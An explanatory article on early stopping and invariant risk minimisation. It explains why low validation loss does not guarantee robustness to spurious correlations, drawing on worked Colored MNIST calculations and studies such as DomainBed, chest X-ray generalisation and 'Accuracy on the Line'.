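# Early stopping on the spread of validation losses across environments, and why lower validation error does not guarantee invariance

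## What are environments, invariant predictors and early stopping?

Early stopping means ending the training of a machine-learning model once its validation loss stops improving. The validation loss is the model's average error on held-out data, which are examples not used to fit the model. Early stopping is standard in training neural networks, and it assumes that the held-out data resemble the data the model will later be used on. That assumption can fail if the training data come from a few sources and the model is meant for a new one, and the validation loss may not reveal the problem.

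In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. They stopped training after three epochs (passes through the training data) without an improvement in validation loss. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital network, in Indiana. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance.

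Much of the 0.931 AUC reflected which hospital an image came from rather than the condition of the lungs. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, and a second network identified the hospital from the image alone more than 99.9% of the time, partly from metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Knowing the hospital cannot help rank patients within a single hospital, and there the original network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The drop in Indiana is therefore a little misleading as a measure of harm.

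Zech and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by assembling cohorts that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both training hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be chance.

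Larger models have not removed the problem. Pathology *foundation models* are general-purpose networks, trained on huge collections of tissue images, that other developers build on. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) covers ten of them, and all ten strongly encode the medical centre an image came from. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) reduced the effect by further training in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. An index of how far biology outweighs the medical centre in a model's internal features rose from 0.72 to 0.87, averaged over ten models.

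*Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2021) changed the stopping rule instead, ending training when the validation losses of the separate sources were close enough to each other. Its method, meta-IRM, comes from a line of research that has its own terms.

### Environments, risk and spurious features

An *environment* is one of several sources of data for the same task, each with its own distribution of inputs and labels. It may be a hospital, a camera or a year. Many authors call it a "domain". *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang et al., 2023), for example, treats four public collections of chest X-rays as four environments.

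The *risk* of a model f in environment e is its expected loss there:

R_e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X_e), Y_e)]

Here X_e and Y_e are a random input and its label from environment e, and ℓ is the loss on a single example. For classification the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.303 when it is 0.1. We can't compute a risk exactly because it is an average over a whole distribution, so we estimate it with the average loss on held-out examples from e.

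*Empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM, is ordinary training. It pools all the examples and looks for the model with the lowest average loss. If every environment contributes the same number of examples, this amounts to minimising the mean of the environments' losses. ERM ignores which environment each example came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, argue that this wastes information, because unreliable correlations can be identified by how they vary across environments.

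Their example is a classifier of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so a network can do well by relying on the landscape, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength differs. Grass is a *spurious feature*, an input feature whose relation to the label changes between environments.

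Medical data contain many such features. Zech and colleagues found that 41.1% of portable scans from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from its emergency department. They also found that a network could identify the department correctly for every test image. Another hospital may distribute its patients and scanners differently, and the same cue would then mislead the network.

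Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built an extreme version in *Stable but Wrong*. Without altering any images or labels, they selected real X-rays from the PadChest collection so that the beam had passed from front to back in every image of an enlarged heart and from back to front in every normal image. The resulting model was right on 97.9% of a validation set with the same pattern, but on about 40% of a test set that broke the pattern.

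The beach and the broken pattern are both *out-of-distribution* data, meaning data from an environment that differs from those used in training. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, explains the term with a translation program trained on United Nations documents. New UN documents are in-distribution for this program, but requests from ordinary users are out-of-distribution because they use other words and looser sentences. Arjovsky adds that generalizing to out-of-distribution data is impossible without assumptions about what the new data share with the old.

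### Invariant predictors

The assumption behind invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, is that some features keep the same relation to the label everywhere. To state it, split a model into two parts: a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The whole model is w ∘ Φ, first Φ and then w. IRM looks for the pair with the lowest total risk over the training environments, subject to this constraint:

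w ∈ arg min over w′ of R_e(w′ ∘ Φ), for every training environment e

The constraint holds if, with the features held fixed, the same classifier is among the best in every environment. The features and that classifier together form an *invariant predictor*. For cross-entropy and squared error, Arjovsky and colleagues give an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. Whenever a given value of the features occurs in two environments, the average label for that value must be the same in both.

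Grass fails this condition because an image with a green background is more likely to show a cow in one country than in the other. The animal's shape should satisfy it. The model must also have low risk, because a model that ignores its input and always gives the same probability is useless but still invariant if the label is equally common in every environment.

The constraint puts one minimisation inside another, which makes the problem hard to solve directly. Arjovsky and colleagues approximated it with a penalty on the gradient of each environment's risk. Bae and colleagues kept the nested form and solved it by meta-learning, which trains a model by repeatedly adapting it to different tasks. A third method, V-REx, penalises differences between the environments' risks.

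All of these use only the training environments, because nobody has data from the others. Users want invariance across every environment where the model might be used, which is a stronger property than invariance across the training environments. A feature can behave the same way at two hospitals by coincidence, or because both bought the same scanner, and then behave differently at a third. In the extreme case where the environments are random halves of a single dataset, every feature is invariant across them apart from sampling noise, so comparing them cannot show which features would change elsewhere.

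The pneumonia data show another way a predictor can have one of the two properties without the other. If the only feature is the hospital's identity, the best classifier gives every patient at Mount Sinai a 34.2% chance of pneumonia and every patient at the NIH a 1.2% chance. A single classifier can do both, since no Mount Sinai image occurs in the NIH data. This classifier satisfies the constraint over the two training hospitals, even though it uses no information about the lungs and has no basis for a prediction about a patient in Indiana, because the constraint can detect an unreliable feature only where the feature's values overlap between environments.

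Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments when the relations are linear and the training environments differ enough from one another. The proof needs about d − r + d/r training environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number of independent directions that the representation keeps. That comes to 7 for ten dimensions and five directions, but it can be much larger for images, which have thousands of dimensions. They had no comparable theorem for nonlinear models such as neural networks, although two environments were often enough in their experiments.

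### Early stopping with one environment and with several

A network with millions of parameters can go on lowering its training loss by memorising individual examples, long after it has ceased to improve on new ones. Early stopping guards against this. The common version uses a number called *patience*, and it runs as follows:

1. Set aside part of the data as a validation set.
2. After each epoch, measure the loss on the validation set and save the model's parameters. The saved parameters are a *checkpoint*.
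3. Count the epochs since the validation loss last reached a new low. An equal value does not count as an improvement.
4. When the count reaches the patience, stop, and keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss so far.

Suppose the validation losses are 0.60, 0.52, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 and the patience is three epochs. The loss is lowest at epoch 3 and doesn't improve over the next three epochs, so training stops after epoch 6 and the checkpoint from epoch 3 is kept. Validation loss fluctuates, so a run with too little patience can stop before the loss falls further, while too much patience wastes computing time. Checks can also be scheduled by training steps instead of epochs. Compton and colleagues checked every 500 steps with a patience of ten checks, so a run ended after 5,000 steps without improvement.

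This procedure combines a *stopping rule*, which determines when training ends, with a *selection rule*, which determines which checkpoint to keep. The two are easy to confuse because patience-based stopping uses the same number for both, but one can also train for a fixed length and then choose among all the checkpoints.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared selecting a checkpoint after training with deciding when to stop, using 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. When every checkpoint was available, choosing by the final measure of interest, such as accuracy, often worked as well as choosing by a validation loss, or better. When the same measure also decided when to stop, using accuracy could give markedly worse results. A likely reason is that accuracy changes in jumps and can stay flat for many epochs while the loss is still falling slowly. A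 good selection rule is therefore not necessarily a good stopping rule, and Bae and colleagues state their criterion as a stopping rule.

With several environments there is a further choice, namely where the held-out data come from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe three arrangements:

- Split each training environment, 80% for training and 20% for validation in their experiments, and pool the validation parts into one set.
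- Leave out one whole training environment at a time, train on the rest, measure accuracy on the absent one, and average over all such runs. The settings with the best average then go into a final run on all the training environments.
- Take validation data from the test environment itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not accept it as a valid benchmark, since in real use the test environment is unknown.

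Pooling takes the least computation and is closest to ordinary practice, and it estimates how the model will perform on more data from the same environments. Leaving an environment out comes closer to measuring performance in a new environment, but it multiplies the number of training runs. With only two training environments, each run uses data from just one, so the model has no variation across environments from which to learn what is invariant.

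To measure the spread of the validation losses, we split each environment as in the first arrangement but keep the validation parts separate, so that every checkpoint has one loss per environment. The mean validation loss is the average of these losses, and it equals the pooled loss if the parts are the same size. The spread is their standard deviation, which can't be computed from the pooled loss alone.

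### Colored MNIST

To evaluate these rules, we need a case in which we know which feature is spurious and how strongly it correlates with the label. Arjovsky and colleagues built one from MNIST, a standard dataset of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9, then flipped it with probability 25% to get the final label, which the model must predict. Last, they coloured the image red if the final label was 1 and green if it was 0, but swapped the colour with a probability that depends on the environment.

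| Environment | Colour disagrees with label | Accuracy from colour alone | Best accuracy from shape alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 20% | 80% | 75% |
| Second training environment | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| Test environment | 90% | 10% | 75% |

A model that reads every digit perfectly is only 75% accurate in each of the three environments, because a quarter of the labels were flipped and no longer match the digit. Colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training environments, but very poorly in the test environment.

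Of the two features, only shape satisfies the IRM constraint. If the two labels are equally common, a red image has label 1 with probability 80% in the first training environment and 90% in the second, so no single classifier on colour is optimal in both. The label matches the shape with probability 75% in each environment. In experiments by Arjovsky and colleagues, a network trained by ERM scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment, while one trained on greyscale copies of the images scored 73.5% and 73.0%.

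## Why can validation loss fall while a model learns a spurious correlation?

Bae and colleagues justified their stopping rule on the grounds that a model can reduce its validation loss by learning spurious correlations, so a low loss does not prove invariance. This can happen because the validation data come from the training environments and so contain the same spurious correlations as the training data.

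If a network trained on Colored MNIST learns that red means label 1, its training and validation losses fall by about the same amount, because red images carry label 1 just as often in both sets. If it memorises one image of a 3 with a flipped label, its training loss falls, but its predictions on other images don't improve and may get worse. A gap between training and validation loss is therefore evidence of memorised noise, but not of reliance on a cue that both splits share. Patience-based stopping ends training only when validation loss has stopped improving for a while, so learning colour prolongs the run.

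The published accuracies fit this account. Bae and colleagues' ERM network was 88.6% accurate on new images in which colour disagreed with the label 10% of the time, close to the 90% that colour alone would give. Arjovsky and colleagues reported 87.4% training accuracy for ERM, about 2.4 points more than any predictor can average without memorising examples. Comparing training with held-out accuracy would reveal the gain from memorisation, but not the network's dependence on colour.

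### The best achievable loss

The same thing happens with any feature that carries extra information about the label. Write S for the shape of the digit, C for its colour and Y for the label. With cross-entropy, the best predictor from a given set of features outputs the true probability of each label given those features. Its expected loss is the *conditional entropy*, written H(Y|S) if the only feature is shape. Over the pooled training environments,

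H(Y|S,C) ≤ H(Y|S)

A predictor with access to both shape and colour can ignore colour, so the best such predictor does at least as well as the best one that uses only shape. Their losses are equal only if colour and label are independent given shape. Otherwise, colour lowers the best achievable loss on validation data as much as on training data, whether or not the correlation holds in another environment.

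This can happen even when colour is the weaker feature. If colour agreed with the label only 60% of the time, adding it to shape would still lower the best loss from 0.562 to 0.547.

### Shape against colour in numbers

We can calculate the losses on Colored MNIST from its probabilities, without training a network. A predictor that reads only the shape should give its preferred label a probability of 75%, since it is right that often. Its expected loss is

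−0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 = 0.562

in both training environments, and also at test time.

A predictor that uses only colour has no information about which environment an image came from, so it must use the same confidence in all of them. Its average training loss is lowest at 85% confidence, the mean of its 80% and 90% accuracies in the two training environments. The loss is then 0.1625 on an image where colour agrees with the label and 1.8971 on one where it disagrees. In the first environment, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.1625 + 0.2 × 1.8971 = 0.509. The same calculation gives 0.336 in the second environment, where colour agrees with the label on 90% of images, and 1.724 in the test environment, where it agrees on 10%.

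A third predictor combines the two features in the best way for the pooled data.

| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Mean | Spread | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape alone | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0 | 0.562 |
| Colour alone | 0.509 | 0.336 | 0.423 | 0.087 | 1.724 |
| Shape and colour | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.354 | 0.068 | 1.381 |

Colour has a lower validation loss than shape in each training environment, so choosing between them by mean loss would select colour. Choosing by the spread of losses across environments would select shape. The spread works here because a quarter of the labels are flipped in each environment, which makes the shape predictor's losses equal.

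The combined predictor has the lowest mean loss, but it is no more accurate than the predictor that ignores shape. When shape and colour disagree, it assigns a probability of 65% to the label that colour suggests, so shape affects its confidence but never its final answer. Both predictors are right on 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images.

If a network starts by assigning each label a probability of 50%, then learns colour, then adds shape, its mean validation loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.423 to 0.354, which would look like a healthy training run.

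### If the stable feature already determines the label

The argument so far applies only when the spurious feature C, such as colour, adds information about the label Y beyond what S provides. In many tasks it adds none. When the label is hair colour, for example, the hair visible in a photograph determines the label, whatever else correlates with it in the training set. H(Y|S) and H(Y|S,C) are then both zero, so one would expect ordinary training to avoid the spurious correlation.

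*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a linear model can rely on a spurious input even when another input predicts the label perfectly. Each of the 1,000 training examples had 300 inputs. One input always equalled the label. Another, ten times larger in scale, agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. After 50,000 epochs the training loss was around one billionth, but accuracy was below 40%, worse than random guessing, on test data where the second input agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

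This happens because gradient descent on this loss drifts towards the classifier that separates the training examples with the smallest weights. A small weight on the oversized input classifies 90% of the examples correctly, and the model can memorise the other 10% through the noise inputs. Together, these weights are still smaller than the large weight the model would need on the input that is always right.

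Validation loss is less misleading in this situation. Puli and colleagues found the model about 90% accurate on new examples where the unreliable input agreed with the label and about 30% accurate on the others. Its overall accuracy on new data from the training distribution was therefore roughly 84%, against 100% for a model that used the reliable input. A validation set would rank the reliable model first if training ever produced it. The problem lies in training, so Puli and colleagues changed the loss function to penalise predictions that are correct by too wide a margin. Colored MNIST is a harder case because some of its labels are flipped, so colour can improve predictions even for a model that already uses the digit's shape.

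### Which feature do networks learn first?

Early stopping selects a point during training, so the order in which a network learns features matters as well as what it has learned by the end. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) tracked this order on a two-class version of Colored MNIST in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. The network learned colour rapidly at the start, and the digit became dominant only later. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) found a similar pattern on *Waterbirds*, a standard test set of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The part of the network's output that came from spurious features settled much sooner than the part that came from the bird.

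*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) illustrates the mechanism with artificial data made of strings of +1s and −1s. In one set-up, the label was the product of ten particular entries, and the spurious feature was the product of four others, which agreed with the label 90% of the time. At the start of training, the gradient towards the spurious feature is far larger, and the gap grows exponentially with the difference in complexity between the two products. The network therefore learns the spurious feature first.

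Once the network has learned the spurious feature, it learns the harder, stable feature more slowly. Let q be the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and suppose the network already predicts from that feature with confidence q. Each example's gradient is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label, which is 1 − q when the feature agrees with the label and q when it doesn't. The average over all examples is 2q(1 − q), compared with ½ if there were no spurious feature. The gradient towards the stable feature therefore shrinks to 4q(1 − q) of its normal size, which is 36% for q = 0.9 and about 4% for q = 0.99.

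LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a stronger result for a two-layer network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their setup, the label depends on whether two inputs are equal, and a third input agrees with the label most of the time. The weights on the third input grow exponentially fast and then suppress learning of the true rule. If exceptions to the spurious correlation are rare enough, a network trained for as long as it would take to learn the true rule on its own misclassifies almost every exception, even though it classifies almost all other examples correctly.

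With more exceptions, the network can recover. For an idealised version with one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derived that the true rule grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions. The rate is 0.40 if 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 if 1% are, so the stable feature takes more than four times as long to catch up in the second case. Their simulations of full networks broadly agree, although this part of the theory is incomplete.

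Qiu and colleagues found that the early spurious phase and the late stable phase can overlap. When a network could learn the features piece by piece, as is probably common in real data, it learned the spurious and stable features at the same time. The networks also usually kept the spurious feature. Given unlimited fresh data, they eventually learned the stable feature perfectly even at q = 0.99, but the neurons devoted to the spurious feature kept their weights. Those weights faded only when the correlation was weak, at around q = 0.6.

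Training settings also affect how much a network relies on the spurious feature. Li and colleagues found that smaller batches reduced reliance on colour and that random pixel noise increased it. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), a network trained with the optimiser Adam learned the stable feature more fully than one trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, on data much like those of Qiu and colleagues. High learning rates can also reduce reliance on the spurious feature. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes Colored MNIST runs in which training repeatedly reset a neuron's growing use of colour, each time with a single large update, presumably after the network processed images that contradicted the colour cue. These effects make it hard to predict the epoch by which a network will have stopped relying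 on the spurious feature.

### When stopping early helps and when it hurts

Stopping early hurts if the model learns the stable feature late and that feature is worth learning. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), models learned to turn statements into questions from sentences that fitted both a rule about word order and a rule about grammatical structure. Accuracy on new sentences of the same kind levelled off early. Models stopped at that point averaged under 40% on sentences where only the structural rule worked, while models trained to the end averaged nearly 90%. On a second task, changing the tense of verbs, the average rose from under 50% to nearly 80%. The validation set could not have shown this improvement, because both rules gave the right answers on it.

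It is less clear how common such late gains are. *Grokking* is a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training set, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that it seldom appears outside the narrow setting where researchers first saw it. There is better evidence for gradual gains. In *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations* (2021), Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues trained an image classifier for 1,000 epochs, although 100 were enough for validation accuracy to converge. Across four datasets, each with three levels of variety in the training images, out-of-distribution accuracy improved in 9 of the 12 cases, by up to 22.2 percentage points.

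The experiments by Sakai and colleagues are good evidence that performance in new conditions can still be changing after validation accuracy converges, but weaker evidence that longer training removes a spurious cue. They tested on unseen combinations of object with orientation, position or lighting, and they note that such shifts need not involve spurious correlations. They also chose learning rates by out-of-distribution accuracy in a separate trial, which a user without data from the new environment could not do.

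A similar mismatch occurs in language models. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, fine-tuned for 50 epochs to carry out simulated household tasks. Validation loss reached its minimum within a few epochs and then rose steadily, while the success rate on harder, unfamiliar tasks could keep improving much later. Success on familiar tasks could also keep improving, so part of the mismatch must come from the difference between predicting the next word and finishing a task. In some runs, performance also dropped sharply late in training.

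On Colored MNIST, there is little reason to expect longer training to help, because the labels are flipped often enough that the predictor with the lowest loss uses colour. Memorisation also favours colour. To reach zero training loss, a network that relies on shape must memorise the 25% of images whose label doesn't match the digit, while one that relies on colour must memorise only 15%.

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analysed this effect for linear models with more parameters than examples. They assumed that the stable feature predicts every label perfectly until noise flips some of them. A model that relies on a spurious feature matching 85% of the clean labels must then memorise 15% more of the data than one that relies on the stable feature. If noise flips a quarter of the labels, this difference falls to 7.5%, which reduces the spurious solution's disadvantage.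 When they trained networks on noisy Colored MNIST for 20,000 steps, ERM memorised the noisy labels, whereas IRM and V-REx with strong penalties largely did not. On real datasets, they found no consistent advantage for either IRM or V-REx.

Stopping early is useful when researchers want a network that relies on the spurious feature, as in methods that discover environments in data without environment labels. These methods train a first classifier, divide the training examples by whether it classifies them correctly, and pass the two groups to a second training method as environments. On Waterbirds, 95% of the training images show a bird on its usual background. A first classifier stopped early relies on the background and makes its mistakes on the other 5%, which gives the division the second method needs. If it is trained for longer, it memorises the exceptions, and its mistakes no longer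 identify them.

*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) reports that the final model's results depend heavily on when the first classifier is stopped. On Waterbirds, stopping it at exactly the right moment gave the final model a *worst-group accuracy* of 79%, compared with 68% without early stopping. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background a model handles worst. Ordinary ERM reached 61%, and a model given human labels for the groups reached 87%. The 11-point gain from early stopping therefore reflects how well the first classifier sorted the data, and doesn't show that stopping the final model early makes it more invariant.

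Choosing when to stop training required a validation set with human group labels, which these methods are meant to replace. Pezeshki and colleagues avoided this problem by training two networks on separate halves of the data and having each reproduce the other's confident mistakes, which also gave 87% without early stopping. Even stopping at the best time may not be enough when the spurious and stable features develop together. Qiu and colleagues found that, on their harder datasets, the examples an early-stopped model identified overlapped poorly with the true exceptions, and giving those examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy.

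Early stopping can also help preserve a correction to a model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses what happens when training resumes after an intervention deletes a spurious feature. The model starts relearning the feature at the first step, but it also puts more weight on the stable features that correlate with it. A short run can therefore keep reliance on the spurious feature low in exchange for slightly higher loss, which suits fine-tuning better than training from scratch. If the two kinds of feature are uncorrelated, stopping early doesn't help. Ordinary validation loss can't be used to decide when to stop, because it keeps falling as the deleted feature returns.

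## How often does choosing by average validation performance go wrong?

Average validation loss can favour a spurious feature. To measure how often this happens, researchers train many models on the same environments, choose the one with the best average validation performance, and check in a new environment whether another model does better. Most choose by accuracy or AUC instead of loss. On Colored MNIST, relying on colour improves both accuracy and loss, so choosing by either favours the same feature.

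### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed testbed because earlier papers had chosen their models inconsistently, and some hadn't explained how they chose. They compared nine training methods, including ERM and IRM, on seven image datasets. For each method and test environment, they drew 20 random settings of hyperparameters such as the learning rate. They then picked one of the 20 models in each of the three ways described earlier: pooled validation data, leaving one environment out, and the oracle. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

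With pooled validation data, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy in unseen environments, and the best other method averaged 67.2%. Under all three selection rules, no method beat ERM by more than one point on average. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were more cautious, acknowledging that some competing methods might overtake ERM if given the same larger network and careful tuning.

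The differences between selection rules matter more here than those between methods. ERM averaged 68.9% with the oracle, about two points lower when choosing on pooled validation data, and 63.8% when choosing by leaving one environment out. Nearly all of the two-point gap came from two datasets. The oracle's advantage over pooled validation was 6.5 points on Colored MNIST and 5.5 on Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap wildlife photographs, but at most 1.4 on each of the other five. The true gap could be larger, because the oracle considered only the final checkpoint of each run and would have missed a better one from the middle of training.

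On Colored MNIST with pooled validation data, ERM averaged 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. Each figure is an average over three experiments, with a different environment held back for testing each time, so averages near 50% don't show that either method was guessing.

| Colour disagrees with label in test environment | Average disagreement in training data | ERM, pooled validation | IRM, pooled validation | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
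|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| 20% | 50% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 73.1% | 72.8% |
| 90% | 15% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| Average accuracy | | 52.0% | 51.8% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

In the first two rows, the training data includes the reversed environment. Colour disagrees with the label about half the time across that data, so it is almost useless for prediction, and even ERM learns the digit's shape. Only the third row is the usual Colored MNIST test, where both methods scored what a classifier using only colour would score.

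From the same 20 settings, the oracle chose IRM models that averaged 65.2% in the reversed environment, so the selection rule changed IRM's result by 55 points. It mattered less for ERM, which reached only 30.0% even with the oracle, because a selection rule can only choose among the models that training produced.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a similar dependence on the mix of environments. Adding another environment with the usual link between colour and label left a wide gap between the worst environment and the typical one, but adding one with the link reversed nearly closed that gap.

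Leaving one environment out for validation did not help on Colored MNIST. In the usual test, ERM again scored 10.0%, because colour correlates with the label in the same direction in both training environments, and a model that learns colour in one does well in the other. When the reversed environment was among the training data, ERM dropped from about 73% to about 46%. This is probably because each run trained on a single environment and networks that learned colour failed on the one left out, so the rule favoured settings under which the network learned almost nothing.

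### Validation data from a separate hospital environment

A fourth option is to keep one environment only for validation. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared this with pooled validation data, using eight training methods on hospital records and chest X-rays. The records covered 30,680 intensive-care patients in the United States, and the task was to predict from the first 48 hours whether a patient would die in hospital. The training environments were the Midwest, West and Northeast, the test environment was the South, and the validation environment was patients from hospitals with no recorded region.

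On the original data, the choice of validation set made little difference. ERM's AUC in the South was 0.879 with pooled validation data and 0.871 with the separate environment. However, the South was hardly out-of-distribution, since ERM did as well there as a model trained on southern patients. Performance on the X-rays did drop between hospitals, but validating on a separate environment still didn't help. ERM's average AUC over eight diagnoses was 0.862 with pooled validation data and 0.845 with the separate environment.

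Zhang and colleagues then created a stronger shift by adding an artificial input to the intensive-care records. The input was the true outcome, flipped with 50% probability in the validation environment, 90% in the test environment, and lower probabilities in most of the training environments.

| Flip probability in the three training environments | ERM's test AUC, pooled validation | ERM's test AUC, separate environment |
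|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10%, 20% | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | 0.694 | 0.697 |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| No added input | 0.879 | 0.871 |

In the first row, the model chosen on pooled data ranked patients worse than chance. Choosing on the separate environment more than doubled the AUC, though a model that ignored the added input would have reached about 0.87. In the other rows, the two rules gave practically equal results.

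Methods designed for invariance had the same problem in the first setting. IRM scored 0.347 and V-REx 0.349 with pooled validation data, compared with 0.733 and 0.612 with the separate environment. The strength of V-REx's penalty was one of the hyperparameters to be chosen, and the method's low score with pooled data suggests that such a penalty achieves little when its strength is chosen by average validation performance.

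The gain in the first row depends on having the right validation environment. The added input carried no information in that environment, so any model that relied on it performed worse there. Zhang and colleagues designed the environment to lie between training and test, and they said the result was to be expected. A hospital network would need to already have such an environment, without knowing which correlation will break.

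A less direct shift had a smaller effect. Zhang and colleagues removed some intensive-care patients from the dataset so that the death rate was far higher for men than for women in the training data, and lower for men than for women in the test data. ERM's AUC differed by less than 0.04 between the two selection rules, whether or not the model received the patient's sex as an input.

### Accuracy on the line

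The best evidence for ordinary validation comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), for which Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on new data from the training distribution against its accuracy on data from a different distribution. On many pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a straight line once the scale was stretched near 0% and 100%. R² measures this fit as the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for.

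| Training data | Out-of-distribution data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of objects | A newly collected version, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | A newly collected version, ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region in 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap photographs, pretrained models | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
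| Camera-trap photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy still fell in the new environment, but the models kept roughly the same order. Where this holds, the model with the best validation accuracy is also close to the best choice for the new environment. Miller and colleagues also evaluated networks after every epoch on CIFAR-10, and the checkpoints lay on the same line, with an R² of 0.99, so early stopping only moved a model along it. They found the same on four further shifts, including the satellite images. On data like these, it's reasonable to stop when the average validation performance levels off, and it's hard to see what a measure of stability could add.

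The strength of the correlation matters for choosing among good models. With an R² of 0.997, the standard deviation of the scatter around the line is only 5% of the standard deviation of the models' out-of-distribution accuracies. With an R² of 0.881, it is 34%, which is enough that models with similar validation accuracy can rank differently on out-of-distribution accuracy.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. The clearest was Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate on the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. The variation remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation between the two accuracies.

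Validation accuracy on Camelyon17 is uninformative rather than misleading, since it cannot separate good models from useless ones. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports a similar result for *provenance shift*, in which the mix of labels from each data source changes between training and use. Across five random seeds, worst-group accuracy on the training distribution did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy after the shift. Five runs are too few to measure a correlation well, but they show that good validation results can accompany quite different results elsewhere.

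### When better validation accuracy means worse accuracy elsewhere

A negative correlation is worse, because choosing by validation accuracy then tends to reject the best models. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, where ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution. They took ten networks that other researchers had trained on Camelyon17 from different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each, with ten new seeds and for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 ERM models.

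For nearly all of the ten networks, accuracy at the new hospital fell as accuracy at the training hospitals rose. The seed for the last layer made little difference, so the pattern came mainly from the number of epochs. Training longer improved validation accuracy slightly but made the model worse at the new hospital. Patience-based stopping would fail in this case because it continues training while validation accuracy improves.

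These models had a narrow range of validation accuracies, and in some cases the trend was visible only on close inspection. Teney and colleagues therefore trained a second, much larger set of models with an extra loss term that pushed them to rely on different features. These models covered a wider range, and the negative trend became obvious. In some plots, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with validation accuracy, then declined as validation accuracy kept rising.

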